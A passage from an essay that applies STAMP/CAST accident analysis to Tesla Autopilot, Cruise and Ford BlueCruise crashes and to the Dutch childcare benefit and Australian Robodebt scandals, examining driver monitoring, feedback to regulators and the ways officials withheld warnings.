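| Driver over Autopilot | Switching it on or off, setting the speed, steering or braking | A view of the road; icons and alerts on the dashboard | A warning that Autopilot had left its lane or missed an obstacle |
| Autopilot over driver | Visual and audible alerts; in the end, stopping the car | Force on the steering wheel | Where the driver was looking |
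| Tesla over both | Software updates; the owner's manual; on-screen warnings | Data from the cars; complaints; service visits | Analysis of how drivers used Autopilot |
| NHTSA over Tesla | Defect investigations and recalls | Crash data; Tesla's answers to questions | How often drivers misused Autopilot |

The first two rows are unusual because the driver has to notice the software's mistakes, while the software has to detect when the driver has stopped watching for them. If both checks fail at once, as they did in Mountain View, nothing else in the car can correct the error.

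### Steering-wheel torque as a measure of attention

To check whether a driver was paying attention, Autopilot measured torque, the slight turning force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one, and finally stopped the car. Touching the wheel reset the sequence.

Steering-wheel torque can understate or overstate a driver's attention. The system may not detect hands resting lightly on the wheel, and a driver with one hand firmly on it may be reading a phone. Later software also counted using a turn signal or the cruise-control lever as engagement. The NTSB objected in both reports that driving is a visual task and that a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw, because it showed whether the valve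 had been signaled to close rather than whether it was closed.

In the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed its first warning seven times, went on to the first chime six times and never reached the second. The NTSB does not say whether he touched the wheel each time in response to a warning, but the matching numbers make it likely. If so, the warning loop reliably got him to respond to alerts, but nothing in it depended on whether he then looked at the road. He may have come to believe that touching the wheel every few minutes was all he had to do.

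The feedback was also slow. At Williston, the first warning came after one to five minutes with hands off the wheel at speeds above 45 mph, and there was usually no warning below that speed. Tesla tightened the timing in September 2016, but in the conditions at Mountain View a driver could still go three minutes without touching the wheel before the first alert. In the last 15 minutes of that trip, the driver took his hands off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds without getting an alert. Less than six seconds passed between Autopilot's turn into the gore and the impact.

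Tesla could have warned drivers sooner. European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe met them. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla shortened the American delays too, to 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. A car going 90 mph covers a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds. The NTSB thought these delays were still too long to prevent most crashes, since NHTSA had found that drivers usually have less than three seconds to react. Faster alerts would also still depend on whether the driver touches the wheel, and might only teach drivers to touch it more often. A camera that follows the driver's head, which Cadillac introduced on a 2018 model, comes closer to measuring attention.

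### What the Mountain View driver knew

The word "overreliance", which the NTSB uses in its probable cause, does not fully explain the Mountain View driver's mental model of Autopilot. He knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. On 19 March, four days before the crash, he wrote to a friend that it had almost led him into the median "again". In the car's data, investigators found two earlier episodes, on 27 February and 19 March, in which Autopilot steered left near the gore. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. Yet according to his phone logs, the game was running during his drive to work every day that week, including 19 March.

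A CAST analyst would ask how the drive looked to a driver who had seen the danger and still played a game. Each time he avoided the danger, he may have become more convinced that he could do so again, or he may have lost track of where he was on the road. There isn't enough evidence to tell. But the evidence weakens the case for better warnings in the manual, because this driver already knew more about the hazard than any manual would have told him.

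Tesla could also have used his corrections, which were recorded in the car's log, since it can collect such data from its cars over the air. But when the NTSB asked for any analysis of driver habits with Autopilot, Tesla's lawyer answered that there was none. The company relied on engineering experience, complaints, social media and reviews of incidents, which he called "subjective and anecdotal". As with Uber's videos of its operators, nobody had the job of learning from the data.

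### A limit that Tesla left to the driver

The NTSB divided Tesla's restrictions on Autopilot into hard constraints, such as wearing a seat belt, which the software enforced, and soft constraints, such as staying on suitable roads, which appeared as instructions. The manual said Autopilot's steering function was for highways that cars enter and leave by ramps, but a driver could switch it on wherever it detected lane markings. The road at Williston had ordinary junctions, so a truck could turn across it.

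The car's process model did classify roads, using the car's position and map data. It treated the first part of the Williston driver's route as "non-preferred" because it had no central divider, and the car let him go no more than 5 mph over the speed limit there. It treated the road where he died as "preferred" because it had a divider, and the car would have let him drive at up to 90 mph. The control algorithm used the type of road only to cap the speed, not to decide whether Autopilot could operate. The process model also relied on the wrong feature, since Autopilot could not handle crossing traffic and a divider does not keep it out. Switching Autopilot off on "non-preferred" roads would still have left it available at the crash site.

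Tesla held that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This has some basis, since the definition of Level 2 makes the driver responsible for supervising, and an automatic limit would also remove the function from attentive drivers. But it relies on the driver's attention to guard against both software mistakes and a bad choice of road, and the car had no good way to tell whether the driver was paying attention. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in circumstances much like those at Williston. The NTSB thought that crash might not have happened if NHTSA had followed its earlier recommendation to check that manufacturers enforced their own limits.

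Restricting Autopilot to certain types of road would probably not have prevented the Mountain View crash, which happened on a divided highway with ramps. The lane lines there had faded, another condition that Tesla warned about and left to the driver to judge.

### The regulator and the NTSB's recommendations

NHTSA opened a defect investigation after Williston and closed it in January 2017. It found no defects, and no incidents in which Autopilot or the emergency braking "did not perform as designed". Leveson's theory warns about this kind of finding, because the Mars Polar Lander's software also performed as designed and the spacecraft was still lost. The NTSB complained that NHTSA had described the torque system without testing whether it kept drivers attentive, and had not examined how often drivers misused Autopilot. NHTSA had the legal power to examine these questions, and its own guidance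 said that a system could pose an unreasonable risk if it failed to account for distracted drivers who must suddenly take over.

In 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. The other five replied, but Tesla did not. The NTSB also asked NHTSA for a way to verify the limits. NHTSA replied that it had no plans for one and would act if it saw a trend of defects. In 2020, the NTSB classified Tesla's lack of response as unacceptable, and asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot for defects and set standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA investigated Autopilot again, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen its warnings to drivers. A later summary on the NTSB's website, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*,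 still lists the lack of performance standards for driver monitoring as a recurring problem.

The NTSB belongs in the control structure, but it can only make recommendations, even though it had better information about these crashes than anyone else. It depends on NHTSA or the manufacturers to act on them, and Tesla could ignore them for years without penalty.

The Mountain View crash also involved a control loop without any software in it, which an analyst looking only for the failure of an AI system would miss. A crash attenuator, a steel cushion that collapses to absorb an impact, protected the end of the barrier. Eleven days before the Tesla crash, a Toyota hit the attenuator at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The highway patrol did not report the damage to the state transportation department, whose workers noticed it eight days later but did not replace the attenuator until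 three days after the Tesla crash. The NTSB concluded that a working attenuator would most likely have saved the Tesla driver's life.

CAST merely restates the NTSB's finding on the attenuator, and the same is true of much of the Tesla analysis. The NTSB had already written about constraints, called an attentive driver an integral part of the system, and criticised both the manufacturer and the regulator. CAST adds only the mismatch between how the car classified roads and the actual hazard, and the connection between the driver's near misses and a company that was not studying them. It doesn't explain why Tesla chose torque or allowed three minutes, because the NTSB reports don't give the reasons.

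### The Cruise car's decision to pull over

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal. She passed in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

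This manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop out of the way of traffic. With a person under the car, it created a hazard, which made it an unsafe control action. The immediate reason was a wrong process model. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which clearing the lane might have been sensible.

Koopman shows how much contrary information the sensors had supplied. The Cruise car had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her, and its camera recorded the Nissan striking her. The software then lost track of her, although she was only a few feet away, and identified her only intermittently after that. Uber's software had lost Elaine Herzberg's history in a similar way. While the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, one of its wheels spun against her body, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. The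 wheel slip eventually triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The control algorithm was also at fault because it let the car move after a collision before anyone had checked the scene. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman suspects that public pressure influenced the design, because stalled robotaxis had blocked streets and fire crews in San Francisco and the city had complained. If he is right, the constraint to clear the road quickly after a crash conflicted with the constraint to stay still until someone knew where everyone was. City officials were pressing for clear roads, and Koopman's account does not indicate that Cruise had ranked staying still above clearing the road.

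The hazard in the Cruise crash was a car moving with a person underneath. A rule against moving after a collision until a human had checked would have covered that hazard, however the person got there. Some Cruise staff dismissed the sequence of events as an "insane hypothetical". They were partly right, since few engineers would have predicted the exact collision involving the Nissan, but the rule would not have required anyone to predict it.

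The software's earlier behavior was also questionable. While the pedestrian was crossing the car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman thinks accelerating may have broken a California rule about slowing for people in crosswalks. Exponent found that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second after she re-entered.

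Koopman argues that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early, and that one could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash showed that a safety driver may not be watching the road, but a collision gets the attention of even a distracted person, so the argument is stronger for the dragging than for the first impact. Uber's operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg, and the Cruise car did not start moving again until 1.8 seconds after its impact.

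### How knowledge of the dragging spread

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. They were not watching the car continuously, but connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman's timelines show how unevenly the information spread from there:

| When | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | Remote assistants | Video and sound of the collision and of the car pulling over |
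| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise's incident response team | A "minor" collision |
| 10:17 p.m. | Contractors at the scene | Blood and skin on the road, and signs that the car had moved after the crash |
| 11:31 p.m. | More Cruise employees | A major accident with an injury |
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | Crisis team | The car had moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| Later on 3 October | City officials | Full video, with discussion of the dragging |
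| Later on 3 October | NHTSA | Reportedly the full video, but no discussion of the dragging and no mention in the written report |
| Later on 3 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nothing about the dragging, by the DMV's account |
| 13 to 16 October | DMV | Full video |
| 2 November | NHTSA | A written report that mentions the dragging |

The six-hour delay inside Cruise was a failure of feedback between two groups that were both supposed to be managing the crash. No procedure passed word of the dragging from remote assistance to the crisis team, which learned of it by going through remote assistance's data. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise spoke to the car's remote assistants until weeks later. Cruise had a written plan for such events, but staff set it aside that night as too laborious and focused on media coverage. A bystander called the emergency services,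 and no one at Cruise seems to have done so.

Koopman notes that more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company met its regulators. Cruise's explanations included a poor internet connection during the DMV meeting and a lack of experience in the filing process, in which a paralegal drafted the report to NHTSA with little oversight. But internal messages show that a senior lawyer and the communications director approved a draft that left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and the company later cut 24 percent of its workforce.

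A CAST analyst would ask why silence seemed reasonable to people at Cruise. Quinn Emanuel attributed it to poor leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's managers felt under siege and thought the press was blaming their car for what the Nissan's driver had done. This partly explains the silence, but CAST has no step for deciding whether anyone meant to mislead, and the remedy depends on the answer. A scripted handover from remote assistance would have fixed the six-hour delay, but it would do little about executives who choose not to volunteer bad news. For that, regulators need a source of information that the company doesn't control, such as direct access to the car's recordings after a serious crash.

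The Cruise case also qualifies a lesson from Tempe, where Arizona required no reports on Uber's tests. NHTSA required Cruise to report after one day, ten days and thirty days, but the first two reports omitted the most important fact. Requiring reports gives a regulator a source of feedback but doesn't ensure that the feedback is complete.

CAST adds more to the two outside reports on the Cruise crash than to Koopman's analysis. Quinn Emanuel's report concentrated on who told whom about the crash, Exponent's concentrated on the car, and both treated safety engineering as outside their task. CAST connects the misclassified impact to the DMV's ignorance of it in a single control structure. Koopman had already made most of that connection without CAST. He also warns that both reports probably present Cruise as favourably as possible and that Exponent's is heavily redacted, so any reconstruction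 based on them has the same weaknesses.

### The same flaws in newer cases

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* is the NTSB's final report on two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB adopted its findings on 31 March 2026. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a car stopped in the centre lane of an interstate and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia a week later, another Mach-E hit two stationary vehicles and killed their drivers. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that neither the Ford drivers nor the automation braked or steered away.

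Steering-wheel torque can't measure attention in a hands-free car, so BlueCruise monitors where the driver is looking. The NTSB had wanted this improvement since the Williston crash, but it found that BlueCruise's monitoring let glances away from the road go unnoticed. In the San Antonio crash, the driver received two alerts in the final 30 seconds but took no action, according to the consumer site CarComplaints in *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. Even when monitoring detects inattention, an alert may be too weak a control action for a driver absorbed in a navigation screen.

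Another missing limit was on speed. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and going about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone, and the NTSB listed Ford's system allowing that speed as a contributing factor. The Williston car had likewise held 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. Higher in the control structure, the NTSB again found insufficient federal oversight and no federal requirement to record data from such systems. It added that manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of crashes that they had to report to NHTSA. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures. That is true, but as with Autopilot in 2017, the absence of such findings does little to show whether the system is safe.

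Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA is also investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their own cars, over crashes into stopped vehicles. The investigation alone doesn't establish that openpilot was at fault, and it is too early to say whether driver monitoring played a part.

A recent crash in Texas does not fit the pattern. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes what seems to be the same crash but names Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. Here the driver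 gave the unsafe command. A CAST analyst would ask why the driver pressed the pedal, and whether a car should always respond to the accelerator when a building is in front of it. Limiting that response would involve a trade-off for Tesla, because drivers need to be able to override the software to correct it.

Outsiders may find it hard to pursue such questions. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings that list one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Engagement alone does not show that a system caused a crash, and redactions in the filings limit what the public can learn about what the cars and their drivers did.

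## Can CAST explain harm done by government algorithms?

Governments use software to calculate benefits, choose whose claims to investigate for fraud, and work out who owes money back. When such a system goes wrong, people lose income, are billed for debts they do not owe, or live under suspicion. The harm reaches one household at a time rather than in a single event like a crash, and officials can take years to recognise that thousands of complaints come from the same failure.

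Two welfare scandals show how well accident analysis can explain this kind of harm. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and three researchers have published an STPA of the events. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that could not show whether they owed any. *Robodebt*, a socio-technical case study, treats the scheme as a failure of information systems, and Whiteford (2021) as a failure of policy. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of it using STAMP, CAST or AcciMap, a related method for mapping the causes of accidents, so the CAST analysis below is a reconstruction.

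### Losses without a moment of impact

Money, legal rights and mental health already count as losses in STAMP, so the method needs no change to cover them. For Robodebt, the losses were the money people repaid but did not owe, the distress the demands caused, and the government's breach of its own law. The hazard was an agency treating someone as a debtor without evidence that it had overpaid her. One recipient might still have her payslips and clear the debt quickly, while another might have lost hers or already be in crisis. The agency could not control these conditions, just as a chemical plant cannot control the wind. The safety constraint is that the agency must not raise a debt until it knows what the person earned in the period for which it paid her.

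The lack of a crash changes the analysis more than these definitions do. Investigators of the Tempe crash could count back from the impact in tenths of a second, and Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers had widely reported false debts. The sequence of events therefore becomes a history of decisions and warnings, and the analyst has to explain why the scheme continued as well as why it began. Feedback is also weaker, because the person who receives a false demand may be the only one able to know it is false, and she may assume the government is right.

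It can also be hard to agree on what the system must not do. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, applied STPA to the two agencies that run much of Dutch social security. Their list of losses includes citizens using benefits they are not entitled to and citizens facing unjust or disproportionate investigations. Reducing the first can easily increase the second. They left specific safety constraints out of scope and reported that such constraints were difficult to define for such a broad system. Welfare lacks the settled definition of an accident that aviation has. They describe Dutch political priorities shifting from efficiency and action against fraud in the early 2010s towards care for citizens by the early 2020s, and recently back towards efficiency.

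The law sometimes settles which constraint to use. Australia's Social Security Act based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so an analyst of Robodebt can take the constraint from the statute without choosing a political side. That approach would work less well in the Netherlands, where the law at the time allowed the tax authority to reclaim a parent's whole benefit if the parent had been overpaid, and the highest administrative court upheld the practice. An analyst who took obedience to the law as the constraint would miss one of the main ways the system harmed families.

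### An STPA of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit pays part of the cost of care so that parents can work. From the late 2000s, and more intensively from about 2014, the tax authority flagged many families as fraudulent, often because of minor errors in their paperwork. It also used ethnic profiling, targeting people with dual nationality. It ordered many families to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and in the worst cases parents lost custody of their children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

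*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, a short 2025 paper by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, identified three mechanisms that made the tax authority's processes hazardous. Each is an example of a problem safety engineers already knew about.

The first is a lack of coordination between controllers. The tax authority kept a central database of risk signals (indications that someone might be committing fraud). Several divisions registered and updated signals, each by its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. The divisions' procedures developed separately, the quality of the data declined, and later decisions relied on that data.

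The second is a runaway feedback loop, in which a process amplifies its own effects. The authority had a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and people stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any signal about that person and sent it to a caseworker for a personal check. More checks gave caseworkers more chances to find an error, or to call an innocent mistake fraud. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test the same risk models, so earlier suspicions influenced who came under suspicion next.

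The third mechanism is a mismatch between mental models. When people unknowingly submitted a faulty return, the authority ticked a box labelled "1x1" on their cases by default, before anyone had assessed them individually. The tick meant that a caseworker needed to look further, but staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and thought it marked a proven case of fraud. They therefore refused these people a personal payment plan.

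*Controlling the Point of Emergence* (Enbergs, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, helps explain the misreading. The collection centre had no direct access to the database and worked from lists that other parts of the authority sent it, so its staff saw the tick but not the record behind it. The STPA identifies the hazard, but a CAST analyst would also ask two questions it does not answer: who told the staff that the tick meant fraud, and why refusing so many payment plans did not lead anyone to correct the mistake.

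Enbergs considered CAST but reasonably chose STPA, because he wanted requirements for designing future welfare systems and other investigators had already studied the scandal. He also suggests that CAST would be better for finding a "root cause", but Leveson designed CAST partly to stop investigators from looking for one.

Enbergs also limited what the study can explain by treating government policy as an outside condition, since the designers of a benefits system cannot change it. Yet by his own account, parliament's demand for tougher action on fraud helped to create a "get them" culture in the tax authority. An analyst using CAST would have to include parliament and the cabinet as controllers and ask what information they had about innocent families. The evidence also needs some care, because Enbergs gathered much of it by having a language model search and summarise official documents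 and news reports. The paper's figure for time on the monitoring list and its account of the "1x1" box are more reliable because they come from an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC.

### How Robodebt created a false debt

The main account of the Australian case is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Most of the facts used here come from the report's overview, as reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

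Robodebt's software applied fixed rules rather than machine learning. It compared the income that people had declared to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, DHS told the person to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the employment period, often a whole year. It then recalculated their benefit as if they had earned the average in every fortnight.

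A simplified example with invented figures shows what could go wrong. Suppose a student benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and the government reduces it by 50 cents for every dollar the student earns above $400. A woman works full-time from July to December, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. In January she stops working, starts a course and claims the benefit. Her employer reports earnings of $26,000 for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.

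| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $200 |
| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $2,600 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $3,900 |

She reported her income truthfully and received exactly what the law allowed, but the software would calculate that she owed $3,900. Robodebt could add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to $4,290. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes a real student whose six months of full-time work were spread over a year in the same way. The problem extended beyond students. In 2014, about 53 percent of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

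The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name appeared differently in the two sets of records. But fixing these faults would not have helped the student in the example, because the division was correct. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the software caused a loss while doing what its specification required. Its process model treated average income as actual income, and its control algorithm raised a debt unless the recipient proved otherwise.

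For years before Robodebt, DHS had matched data with the tax office and used the differences to select about 20,000 files a year. An officer then checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without an officer. The savings depended on this, but officers had been the part of the control loop that found out what a person had really earned.

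### Ministers, departments and recipients as controllers

The control structure looked roughly like this:

| Controller | Means of control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet and ministers | Approving the scheme, its budget and any change in the law | Proposals from departments; letters from welfare groups; the press |
| Department of Social Services (DSS), responsible for social security policy | Policy and legal advice to DHS and ministers | Its own lawyers; tribunal decisions that DHS passed on |
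| DHS | The software's rules; letters; debt collection | Pilots; staff; complaints; tribunal decisions |
| Government and outside lawyers | Advice on what the law allowed | The questions and facts that departments gave them |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Setting aside individual debts | Appeals by recipients |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government | Reports and recommendations | Complaints; documents from the departments |
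| Recipients | Evidence against a debt; appeals | Letters and debt notices |

Recipients come last in the table, but the scheme relied on them to stop false debts. Judged by Ashby's four conditions for a controller, they were badly placed to do so. They had a goal, but they could not observe the process because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Nobody warned them that the software would average a yearly total if they confirmed it, so many had the wrong model of what they were doing. Many could not act either. Some had moved and never received the letter, and others could not get records from employers that had closed. DHS's website told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the scheme asked about income from up to five years earlier. DHS had also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

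DHS had evidence that this safeguard was weak, because only about 40 percent of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. DHS launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. By 27 January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online process, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

The departments' process model was also wrong at a more basic level. They treated a difference between two income figures as a probable debt, and a backlog of differences from earlier years as money waiting to be collected. But a difference did not necessarily mean an overpayment. DHS officers had also already reviewed the files with the largest differences each year, so they had probably recovered most of the money. Political language made the assumption easier to hold. In January 2015, Scott Morrison, then minister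 for social services, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule.

### What happened to the warnings

Some of the earliest warnings came from the officials who designed the scheme. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes a DHS assistant director who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy experts, lawyers or outside groups. Her director agreed but felt he had no time to stop.

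In November that year, DSS's lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and its policy staff gave a similar warning. According to the legal magazine LSJ, there is no evidence that DSS passed the legal advice to DHS at the time. DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 but, according to the broadcaster SBS, never asked directly whether averaging was lawful. An analyst might conclude that the two departments simply failed to share information, as at Uber, where trainers knew about pedestrians that the software could not represent.

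That explanation does not cover what happened next. In February 2015, DHS officials told ministers in writing that, according to DSS, the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the document on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary change. By 3 March, somebody had removed the warning, and the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission noted that a law to permit averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public.

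The consequences became public after September 2016, when DHS went from sending about 1,000 notices in the last part of its trial to sending 20,000 a week. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister for human services to say that averaging was producing false debts. Newspapers reported people in despair and the suicide of a young man. Ministers now had strong feedback, but they defended the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it, and maintained that the system had not changed.

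The Ombudsman opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 because of the number of complaints. DSS supplied a new legal opinion by one of its own lawyers, which allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. DSS withheld the 2014 advice until the Ombudsman pressed for it, then claimed that DHS had since given recipients a chance to correct the figures. This was untrue, because that chance had been part of the plan from the beginning. In an April report, the Ombudsman accepted that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited the report against critics. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good".

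InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that a former senior official at the Ombudsman's office later said the office would have called for the end of the scheme if it had seen all the 2014 warnings. That may be true, but the office eventually had the 2014 advice and could compare it with the contradictory 2017 advice. The Royal Commission found that the acting Ombudsman took none of the steps available to him to get the legal question resolved. Poor feedback therefore explains only part of the Ombudsman's decision.

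The government could also have stopped when recipients appealed. Several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging could not prove that a debt existed. DHS obeyed each decision by recalculating that person's debt from other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. Its arrangements with DSS required it to pass on decisions that raised significant legal issues, but it generally did not. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use them. DHS could therefore treat a general objection to averaging as a series of separate complaints.

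In mid-2018, DHS sent DSS a tribunal decision that averaging was unlawful. DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and the firm wrote in an August draft that the practice was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The scheme was also not meeting its financial aim by then. According to a Canberra Times headline from October 2019, listed in *Robodebt*, the programme had cost $600 million and recovered $785 million.

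Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, DHS recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November, it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

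DSS's lawyers had made much the same point five years before the court did. However, the government could not treat a Federal Court ruling as advice or confine it to one person's file. Australia had many ways to tell ministers and departments that averaging was unlawful, but until 2019 none of them obliged anyone to respond.

### What if they knew?

Investigators using CAST assume that each action seemed reasonable to the person who took it, and ask why. That assumption may be too generous for Robodebt. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved in 2015 could have believed the scheme no longer used averaging or no longer needed a new law. It also found dishonesty, and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

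The National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body, later examined specific events from 2015, 2017 and 2018. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. Calling this "inadequate feedback" makes deception sound like a technical fault.

CAST also has difficulty accounting for political aims. Treating ministers as controllers suggests that they want the safety constraints enforced, but Robodebt's ministers wanted savings. The wider budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Some of the scheme's harshness, such as discouraging people from telephoning, was deliberate. The people who bore the losses also had the least power to change the system. Describing all this as a set of mistaken process models would misrepresent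 it.

The best reply is that a lie is also an action with reasons and effects, and CAST can analyse it as one. An analyst can record that officials misled the Ombudsman, citing the body that established it, and then ask what made this seem worthwhile and why it worked. Removing the individuals would not answer either question, since their successors would have the same incentives and the same opportunities. The Royal Commission divided its work in a similar way. It put referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter, while many of its 57 public recommendations would change how information moves:

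| What happened | What the Royal Commission recommended |
|---|---|
| The legal risk disappeared from the Cabinet proposal | Attach any legal advice on whether the law must change to every version that goes to ministers or other agencies |
| DSS left the 2014 advice out of its first reply to the Ombudsman | A legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and a further power to obtain information |
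| DHS treated tribunal decisions as individual cases | Publish important first-level decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention |
| The law firm's advice stayed in draft | Finalise such advice within three months, or record why not |

These changes would guard against carelessness and make deception harder, but they are not complete protection. A department can avoid attaching unwelcome legal advice by never asking for it, and DHS never asked the direct question in 2015. Requiring each proposal to state whether it needs legislation would not have been enough either, because the 2015 proposal included that statement and it was false. A stronger recommendation is that, where legal advice exists, the proposal must say whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed that advice and agrees with it.

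CAST cannot establish intent, and it should not replace the bodies that can. Those bodies have struggled to do so even with powers to compel evidence. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the anti-corruption commission did not refer Wilson or a second official to prosecutors, partly because key admissions made during its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial. The commission also found that Morrison was not corrupt and attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. A CAST analyst could accept that finding and still ask why a minister who had agreed in February to work on changing the law did not question a March proposal that said no change was necessary.

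Separating the two kinds of inquiry can also help people who were harmed. In TU Delft's *A safe and just algorithm start with a systems perspective*, Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote the Dutch study, argues that a culture of fear and blame at the tax authority made it impossible to put the scandal's victims first. Officials who expect punishment are less likely to report that a system is hurting people. But if an inquiry never names anyone, victims don't learn who was responsible.

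The reply works less well against the objection about political aims. The Royal Commission said preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day. An analyst using CAST can add parliament, courts and elections to the control structure, but the method can't determine what a government ought to want. If parliament had passed a law in 2015 that allowed averaging, an analyst who defined the loss as unlawful debt would have found no loss, even though the student in the example would still have had to pay $4,290. To detect that harm, the analyst would have to count her $4,290 as a loss from the start, whether or not the government did.

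## What is the process model of a neural network?

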